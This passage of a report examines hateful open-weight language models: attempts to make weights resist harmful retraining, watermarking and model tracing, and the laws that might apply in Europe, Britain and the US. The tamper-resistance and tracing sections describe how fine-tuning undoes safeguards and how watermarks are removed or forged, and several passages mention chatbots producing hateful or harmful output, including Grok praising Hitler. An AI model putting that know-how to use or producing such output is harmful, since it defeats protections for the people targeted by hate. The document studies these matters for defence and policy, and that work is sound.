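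The timing does not prove that Ollama caused the growth, since the models also improved that year. But if easier installation attracted developers, harder installation would probably deter some. Ollama could remove unrestricted models from its library, though people would keep the copies they already have. Removal would have little effect on a propaganda network with its own server, but it might lead a teenager who wants a chatbot to write insults about a classmate to give up.

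## Attempts to build open-weight models that resist hateful retraining

Hugging Face and Ollama can make an unrestricted model harder to find, but only after someone has altered it. The base model's developer can act earlier, by preparing the weights before release so that they take more time, money or skill to turn to harmful use. Researchers call this *tamper resistance*, and they usually measure it by how much further training a model withstands before it does what its developer tried to prevent. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome.

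The two main approaches are to leave harmful material out of pretraining and to train the finished model so that later retraining works poorly. Leaving material out has worked much better, but its successes involve specialised scientific knowledge rather than hate.

### Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had another language model list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched all the training data for those terms. If a document contained at least two of them, a small classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) checked whether it was really about dangerous biology.

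The word search cleared more than 90% of the documents, leaving few for the classifier to check. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. This also removed a good deal of harmless biology text, but the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

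The unfiltered model answered 43% of the harder biology questions correctly and the filtered ones about 34%, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers did not present the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

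That retraining took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that finding the right text to train on would be harder. The text they used was a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons research, and its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers put a relevant scientific passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions, as the unfiltered model did.

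Removing only part of the training data on a subject may do very little to limit what a model learns about it. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut. The two scored about the same on biology, though the comparison is rough because they differ in other ways.

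### Filtering single words and training against a subject

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph contains unwanted material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained a classifier to judge each token from the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term in one sentence and a computer security term in the next.

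To measure the damage, the researchers estimated how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, it would need about one seven-thousandth as much computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, it would need about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than these.

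Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second layer in November. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × g(kept text)

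suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × g(medical text)

Here g is the change to the weights that would increase the model's prediction errors fastest, η is a small number that sets the step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary steps make the model better at predicting the text it keeps, and suppression steps make it worse at predicting medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about one billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and the one with suppression needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size. The suppressed model also got worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but much less than at medicine.

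Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. It is also far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures are not comparable because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models with an exam.

Filtering training data has also worked for protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at tasks involving other proteins. It still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

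### Training a finished model to resist change

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead and pay for pretraining on the filtered text. A cheaper option is to train a finished model to resist. The developer collects two sets of text, one showing what the model should still be able to do and one showing what it should not. A method called *circuit breaking* trains the model further so that its internal activity stays the same on the first set but moves in an unrelated direction on the second. The model then becomes incoherent whenever it starts on harmful material.

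Other methods also simulate an attack during training. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the harmful behaviour, or retrains a copy as an attacker would, then adjusts the model's weights to make the attack less effective. The developer repeats this many times in the hope that the model will also resist attacks that were not simulated.

Outside testers have generally been able to undo these defences with modest further training, and the defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason so little training is needed is that the defences mostly hide an ability the model acquired in pretraining, so an attacker has to uncover it rather than teach it again.

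Such methods can still usefully supplement filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both retraining and such a passage.

Few developers report trying any of this. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, mostly in a paragraph or less. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing the effects of deliberately retraining its model, gpt-oss, for harm. Developers may do more than they publish, but they have little commercial reason to, since the work costs money and mainly protects people who are not their customers.

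### Why the same approach fails for hatred

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out toxic content does not have the lasting effect that filtering out a scientific field does. This is the most important finding for hateful models, because the best available defence protects against the misuse of scientific knowledge rather than hateful retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion weights from another research group, one trained on ordinary data and one on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting retraining, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. Both models were small, and the test measured whether they would go along with harmful requests in general, not whether they would write hate speech, but it is still the closest available comparison.

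O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better against knowledge than against propensities, such as a tendency to write hateful text. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. But a model can still learn how people sneer and threaten from novels, and the names of ethnic and religious groups from any encyclopedia.

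Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of their models' training data. The models could then easily tell medical text from other text, because it was full of words they had hardly seen, so training them to refuse medical questions worked well. A model can't recognize toxic text this way, because such text consists largely of words the model has seen many times in harmless sentences.

A shortage of training text might also slow down a would-be bioterrorist, but hateful text is plentiful. The /pol/ posts that Kilcher used are free to download and, even if they average only ten words each, contain several times as much text as the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. Someone who wants a slanted model may not need hateful text at all, since training GPT-4.1 on a few hundred dry answers about economics was enough to shift its politics on other subjects.

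Anyone building a filter for hate would also have to decide what counts as hateful. Casper and colleagues note that harm depends on context and that moderation filters have their own biases. A word list strict enough to catch most racist abuse would also catch survivors' testimony, court reports and articles opposing racism, while a looser one would miss veiled remarks like the one about the hospital queue in Bodrum.

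Filtering training data does affect how a model behaves before anyone retrains it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on text filtered for toxicity generated less of it but were worse at recognising it. This matters to a company that wants its model to detect when a user is leading it towards abuse.

Suppression like that used in *DETER* might do more than filtering, but nobody has reported trying it on hate speech. It worked for medicine partly because the model could get worse at medical text without getting much worse at anything else. Hate speech is less clearly separate from other text, so training a model to predict it badly might also make the model worse at ordinary arguments, jokes and dialogue.

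### Adding 4chan posts to make a model less toxic

If a model needs to be trained on some abusive text to recognise abuse, a developer might do better to leave some in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using the same /pol/ posts as Kilcher. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount of 4chan text. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

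They then gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about 13 demographic groups, and used an automated service to score the replies from 0 to 100 for toxicity. They also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was *steering*, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and pushes the model away from it while it writes. The table compares the version with no 4chan text to the version with 10%.

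| What the researchers did to reduce toxicity | Score with no 4chan text | Score with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained it to prefer better answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With every kind of correction in the table, the model trained on 4chan ended up less toxic than the one that was not. The weak steering result is the most useful in practice. Weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it hardly affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering almost eliminated toxic replies but noticeably damaged that ability.

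Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions of internal activity, so concepts have to share. They define the *entanglement* of a concept as its greatest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is an arrow of length 1 that gives the direction of a concept. The result is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. In a miniature model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more of it will represent it more separately, and steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else. The evidence from the full-sized models fits this, but the difference was small: simple classifiers that read the models'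 internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the training data included 25% 4chan.

The best proportion of 4chan text is uncertain, and a developer would have to find it by experiment. Under steering, toxicity fell until 4chan made up 10% of the data and then rose again, while training on preferred answers worked slightly better at 15%. Fine-tuning on sample answers, a common method, gained less than two points from the 4chan text. These results come from a model far smaller than those in commercial chatbots. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support from work on a different problem. In its experiments, adding invented accounts of AI systems behaving well improved a model's behaviour more than just removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly.

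The method could help a company that hosts its own chatbot and wants it to be civil. With strong steering, specially designed attacks also succeeded less often against the 4chan model than against the clean model (38.5% compared with 46%). But steering is applied while the model runs and is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the file can run it without steering and get the model that scored 49.5 instead of the one that scored 41.4. Someone like Kilcher would be starting with a model already trained on the forum. The model's clearer internal representation of toxicity might even make toxicity easier to increase, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

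Training on preferred answers changes the weights, so its effects would remain in a downloaded copy, but further training could reverse them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that adds regular reflections on safety to a model's pretraining. Hostile fine-tuning led to successful attacks 7% of the time when the provider controlled both the fine-tuning and the running of the model, and 79.5% of the time when the attacker controlled both, as with an open-weight model.

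### Tracing the text and the model

Developers who cannot prevent a model from writing hate may still be able to help others trace its text. They can use a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. In a common design, the software running the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves.

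Suppose 140 words out of 200 did, when chance would produce about 100. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in a hundred million times. In a 20-word post, the same proportion would be 14 words, which unmarked text would reach about once in 17 times. A watermark can therefore identify a long article with great confidence, but it provides little evidence about a one-line insult.

The operator of a hosted model can add a watermark to everything the model writes. Casper and colleagues explain that users of an open-weight model can turn off the part of the software that adds the watermark. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fairly simple changes to a text can remove or weaken watermarks, and that people can forge them. A forger could add a company's watermark to a racist article and blame the company's chatbot.

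Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, for instance by training the model to respond to a secret prompt in an unusual way or by adding a faint pattern to the weights themselves. This kind of watermark is harder to switch off, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks became undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing one to run on a smaller computer. Most copies of unrestricted models on Hugging Face have already been compressed, so people could remove a watermark without trying.

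Statistical tests on the weights of two models can also show whether one descends from the other or whether their developers trained them independently. This could help Hugging Face recognise altered versions of GPT-4chan that a digital fingerprint would miss. Testing one pair of models takes little computing power. Tracing the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, but the company could check each new upload against a short list of banned models.

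Casper and colleagues warn that current tests do not properly handle merged models such as ChanMalion. The tests also identify only a model's ancestors. Most descendants of Llama are harmless, so learning that a model comes from Llama gives a hub no reason to remove it. Developers do not seem to be preparing for this kind of tracing either, as none of the ten models' documentation mentioned it.

A more ambitious idea is *proof of training*, a cryptographic record that would let a developer prove it had left certain data out. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing. It would mainly help honest developers show they had kept their promises, since nobody can make the owner of a hateful model produce one.

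Without a watermark, a detector must rely on the wording alone. It can look for text that a language model can predict unusually well, or it can be trained on samples of human and machine writing. Hateful posts are hard to classify with either method because they are often short, and because a model fine-tuned on a forum learns to write like the people there. Human readers also failed to recognize Kilcher's bots by their writing style or, as far as anyone knows, the Zurich team's comments.

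A platform can remove a racist threat regardless of who wrote it, so detection matters more in influence operations, where a single operator may be behind hundreds of articles or accounts that look independent. Investigators of these operations have learned more from the operators' behaviour and mistakes, such as the prompts left in CopyCop's articles, than from the style of the text.

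## Laws that could apply to a hateful model in Europe, Britain and the United States

None of the technical defences would stop someone from making another GPT-4chan, so it matters whether the law would. Suppose a developer in the European Union repeats Kilcher's project in December 2026. She fine-tunes GPT-J on the /pol/ posts and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. She also opens a website where visitors can try the model, and has bots post its output on a public forum without disclosing that they are bots. European law could be applied to many of the posts fairly easily, while American law would protect most of them. Applying the law to the weights would be harder everywhere.

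### The AI Act and the size of the model

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity. The Act might therefore cover someone who earns money from videos about the model, but not a hobbyist who earns nothing from it.

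A developer's duties depend largely on how much computing went into training. A common estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training text

The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model predicts a fragment, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. GPT-J has about 6.05 billion weights, and EleutherAI trained it on about 402 billion word fragments:

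6 × (6.05 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations

The table sets this beside two versions of Llama and the two legal thresholds.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion weights | 7 × 10²³ |
| Threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

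The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's guidance on the Act. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains that a general-purpose model must exceed this threshold and be able to generate language, images or video. Training GPT-J took about a seventh of the threshold amount of computation, so the model would not normally count as general-purpose.

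This is partly because of its age. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes eight example models in the guidance, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights. All eight are smaller than GPT-J, but each took at least five times as much computing to train, because developers now train on far more text. Someone repeating Kilcher's project today would probably start from a newer model that exceeds the lower threshold, such as the small version of Llama 3.

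Meta would still have the duties for that model. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that people who fine-tune a model become its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For GPT-J, that would mean training on about 134 billion word fragments. Kilcher's collection contains 134.5 million posts, so the posts would have to average about 1,000 fragments each, or the developer would have to train on the collection many times. For the small Llama 3, the average would have to be about 37,000 fragments per post.

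Even a developer who trained a large enough model from scratch could comply without making it any less hateful. The duties on general-purpose models mostly concern paperwork. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* dates them from 2 August 2025. The provider has to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, in which she could state that she had used posts from /pol/. A provider that releases the model under a genuinely open licence can skip the documentation but still owes the copyright policy and the summary.

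The duties become more demanding above 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then test the model and reduce serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society, even if the model has an open licence. GPT-J would have needed nearly 700 times as much computing to reach this threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of the largest models, but GPT-4chan's do not. Although compute is a reasonable rough guide to whether a model can help with a cyberattack, it is a poor guide to whether a model will write racist abuse, which takes very little ability.

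The Act also bans some uses of AI, including manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban might apply to a chatbot that tricks people into violence, but it is less likely to apply to openly racist insults, which don't trick anyone. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to add bans on AI-generated sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, according to MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026). The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments came a year after Grok praised Hitler, but they did not add a similar ban on systems that produce hate speech.

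The bots are more likely to break the Act than the weights are. The Act requires providers to make sure that people talking to an AI system know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text in a way that software can detect. An open licence does not remove either duty. The July amendments gave providers more time to add the marking, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Bots that posed as ordinary forum users would probably break both rules whatever they posted, because the rules deal with concealment and not with hatred.

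### Hosts and hate-speech crimes in the EU

Hugging Face could take the developer's model down, and the EU's Digital Services Act affects when it must. A host is not liable for illegal material a user stores with it unless it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. It must also give people an easy way to report illegal material, but governments cannot make it search everything it stores.

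A report counts as giving the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". That is easier with a post that calls for attacks on Muslims than with a 24-gigabyte file of model weights, because Hugging Face would have to run the model, collect its answers and then take legal advice on whether they made the file itself illegal. One complaint about the model would therefore probably not make the company liable for keeping it.

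Hugging Face would have a stronger legal position if it relied on its own policy against hate speech. The Digital Services Act allows such a policy as long as the host applies it fairly and gives the uploader its reasons.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks that their services create. X is large enough to have these duties, so the Commission can ask whether X assessed the risks of Grok. A small forum where the bots posted would not have them.

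The Digital Services Act treats material as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state. It does not define hate speech itself, and most of the relevant crimes are national. A 2008 EU law, the Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia, requires every member state, at a minimum, to punish people who publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, including by handing out "tracts, pictures or other material". States must also punish some forms of genocide denial. The maximum sentence for these crimes must be at least one to three years in prison.

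The minimum does not cover hatred of women, gay people or disabled people, although many countries have added some of these groups. Countries may also limit the crime to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting. The same post can therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another.

Under German criminal law, the developer could face serious charges over the bots' posts. She chose the training text knowing what it contained and published the bots' output without reading it. Under that law, a person who foresees a likely result and accepts it generally acts with intent, so a court would probably not acquit her just because software generated the words. Prosecutors would still have to identify specific posts that incited hatred, since much of what the bots wrote would be rude or stupid but not criminal.

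A defence lawyer would have better arguments about the weights than about the posts. Germany's main hate-speech offence, section 130 of the Criminal Code, also covers people who produce, stock or supply inciting content so that they or others can distribute it. The code's definition of content includes material held in data storage, but the prosecutor would have to show that the weights contain inciting content and do not merely enable a computer to write it. The section also has exceptions for research, teaching and art. Kilcher suggested that GPT-4chan could help detect toxic text, and that use would fit the research exception much better than putting 30,000 posts on a forum.

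### Hateful speech and incitement under the First Amendment

If the developer lived in Ohio instead, the government could not punish her for most of what her bots wrote. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects hateful opinions, with no general exception for hate speech. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering trademarks that disparage ethnic and other groups. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the court's free speech decisions protect the freedom to express "the thought that we hate".

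The limit on incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a rally where he talked of taking revenge on the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Under its test, a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if three things are true:

- the speaker intends to bring about lawless action
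- the action is imminent
- the speech is likely to produce it

A message urging a crowd outside a mosque to break in could meet all three conditions, but a post on /pol/ claiming that immigrants are destroying the country would not, however vicious. Publishing a model's weights is even further from incitement, because the weights produce no message until somebody runs the model, perhaps months later and for a different purpose.

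American law does punish threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who set a model to send hundreds of threats to one person could easily meet that standard.

Detailed help with a crime can also lose protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The ruling might matter for a model marketed to bomb-makers, but probably less for one that writes racist pamphlets, which do not usually contain instructions for a crime.

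### Whether publishing weights is speech

A government might argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output but not the model file itself. American courts have considered a similar question about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order dealt with what the program did and not with any idea it expressed.

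Weights resemble source code in that researchers publish them so that others can check and extend their work, as Kilcher said he had done. But nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading billions of numbers, as programmers can by reading each other's code, and an algorithm set those numbers. On these grounds weights look more like a machine than an essay, and a court might give them no more protection than the DVD program received.

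An early case suggests that some judges will doubt that even a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 the federal judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court never reviewed the point.

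But treating weights as a machine would not make a law against hateful models constitutional. The order in *Corley* would have been the same whatever film was on the DVD, while a ban on models that promote racial hatred would depend on the opinions in their output. American courts are most hostile to laws that target particular opinions. A government also cannot avoid the First Amendment simply by regulating the tools of publishing. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. By the same reasoning, a ban on printing presses built for racist pamphlets would restrict the pamphlets themselves. A law that required every developer of a powerful model to test it for security risks would have a much better chance, because it would not depend on anyone's opinions.

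### Section 230 and the company that hosts the model

A private company may remove a model that the government could not ban. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services when they remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Under the same section, a service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Hugging Face would therefore have a strong defence if someone sued it for hosting the developer's file or if the developer sued it for taking the file down.

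The law is less clear for someone who runs a model. Section 230 does not protect people who are responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information at issue. When a visitor asks a question on the developer's website and gets a defamatory answer, the model has written the answer and the visitor has supplied only the question. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI would fall outside the protection. The court decided the case on other grounds and did not settle the question.

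The arguments on the other side are that a model's output derives from text other people wrote, and that users can steer it much as they steer a search engine. These arguments are stronger for a model that summarises a newspaper article than for one that invents an accusation. They are weakest for a company such as Gab, which wrote the opinions it wanted into the system prompt.

Section 230 would matter less in a case about hate than in one about defamation or a suicide. It protects services from liability, but lawful hate speech creates no liability, so the target of a racist but lawful post would have nothing to sue over even without Section 230.

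### Texas's ban on systems built to incite

Texas has a more relevant law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of the state's code that contains the act's main rules, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

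The Texas law covers people who give an AI system away as well as those who sell it. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that the law defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A court would have to decide whether a file of weights that nobody is running counts as such a system.

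The developer of a new GPT-4chan would probably be safe for a simpler reason: she did not intend anyone to come to harm. A prank that produces racist posts is not an attempt to incite violence. Gab's Arya casts doubt on the Holocaust, but that is not the same as encouraging a new crime. The law would more plausibly apply to a chatbot that someone had instructed to persuade lonely teenagers to attack a synagogue.

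Enforcement is also slow. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the person 60 days to fix the problem. Anyone who fixes it in that time and explains the changes in writing cannot be sued. xAI would have met that deadline in July 2025, when it disabled Grok after 16 hours. The law leaves unclear whether someone who had published a model's weights could fix the problem just by deleting them from Hugging Face when other people still had copies.

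Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the person could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that nobody could fix. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. But defendants are not liable when somebody else uses their system in a prohibited way. That would protect most people who publish an unrestricted model, since users decide what to ask for.

The word "encourage" could leave the Texas law open to challenge in court, because encouraging a crime at some point in the future is often protected speech under *Brandenburg*. A clause in the law bars interpretations that harm free speech, so judges may narrow the law to speech that states could already punish. The law would then add a civil penalty and an enforcer but cover very little new speech.

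### Britain's offence of making a child abuse image-generator

British law has the clearest example of a ban on a model itself. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating sexual images of children. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the wording covers a file of weights. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anybody used the file to make an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

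Public records suggest that the offence is not yet in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some parts took effect on 29 June. On 25 August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed section 72 as awaiting a start date.

Under the same section, a company that stores such a model for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. People also have a defence if they received the model without asking for it, had no reason to suspect what it was, or were working to prevent or investigate crime. Directors can be personally guilty if they agreed to their company's offence.

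The words "made or adapted" sensibly limit the offence to models that someone built or altered to produce illegal images. They cover a version fine-tuned on abuse images, but not a general image model that might be able to produce an illegal picture if someone tried hard enough. This suits open-weight models because the offence doesn't apply to the original developer when someone else adapts the model.

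The section would be difficult to adapt to racist text. With narrow exceptions, a sexual image of a child is illegal regardless of who has it or why, so a tool built to make such images has practically no lawful use. English law does not treat racist text this way. Under the Public Order Act 1986, it is a crime to publish threatening, abusive or insulting material if the publisher intends to stir up racial hatred, or if this is likely "having regard to all the circumstances". Religious hatred is harder to prosecute, because the material must be threatening and the publisher must intend to stir up hatred.

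Whether a text is illegal often depends on the circumstances in which it appears. A paragraph of Nazi propaganda may be criminal on a leaflet pushed through letterboxes but lawful in a history lesson, a novel or a set of examples for training a hate-speech detector. A developer finishes training a model before its text appears in any of these settings, so a court deciding whether the model was built to produce illegal text would have to guess who was going to read the text, and where.

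A ban on racist text-generators would also be hard to confine to the worst cases. Under the broad meaning of "thing", a few lines of system prompt telling an ordinary chatbot to be racist could count as an illegal generator. A general unrestricted model might not, because its maker adapted it to answer everything and not specifically to write hate. The ban would then cover a novelist's prompt for a bigoted character but not the model a harasser is most likely to use. GPT-4chan is one of the few models that would meet the definition, and even its maker could point to a lawful use in research.

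According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the same Act extended some existing hate-crime offences to cover hostility based on disability, sex, sexual orientation and transgender identity. These offences depend on the hostility behind a particular act, such as an assault. The Act also bans some tools for making sexual images, including "nudification tools" that undress people in photographs, but its hate-crime changes apply to conduct rather than tools.

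British law can still apply to a hateful model's posts. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share material to take down illegal content, including content that stirs up racial hatred, when they learn of it. This is harder to enforce against a forum abroad. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British rules could not override its First Amendment rights.

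### Whether a file of weights is "content"

Many hate speech laws apply to material, writing or content, so whether they cover a model depends largely on whether its weights count as any of these. There is very little case law about hateful models. The closest rulings are two copyright decisions from November 2025 on whether a model contains the works it was trained on.

*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) is a Munich court's judgment in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and the answers contained recognisable lyrics. Web search was off in the versions the lawyers had customised. OpenAI argued that its models had learned only patterns and relationships between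 words.

The court held that the weights contained copies of the lyrics because ordinary technical means could retrieve them, even though nobody could point to the numbers that held a particular song. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy although it discards part of the sound, and to a type of image file that scatters a picture's information through the file.

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photograph agency, argued that the image model Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of photographs used to train it. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an "article" under British copyright law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but ruled that an article that had never contained or stored a copy could not be an infringing copy. According to the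 passages quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025), it was not enough that somebody had made copies while making the model.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that both sides in the London case agreed that the weights did not store the pictures. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced the lyrics, and concluded from this that the weights contained them. A British judge with the same evidence might have ruled differently.

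Both rulings are under appeal, one by OpenAI and the other by Getty. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, when a judge wrote that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Its appeal was due in court in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno on similar grounds. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes the decision as GEMA's second success. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. So a court can order a company to withdraw a whole model because of a small part of what its weights contain, though such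 an order would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

Some lawyers reject the Munich court's view of memory. Pinsent Masons summarises their argument that a model holds only scattered fragments of information and assembles an answer from probabilities in response to a prompt. This fairly describes how a model writes a new sentence, but it is less convincing when a song comes out nearly word for word, because there is a negligible chance of that happening unless the weights contain some record of the song.

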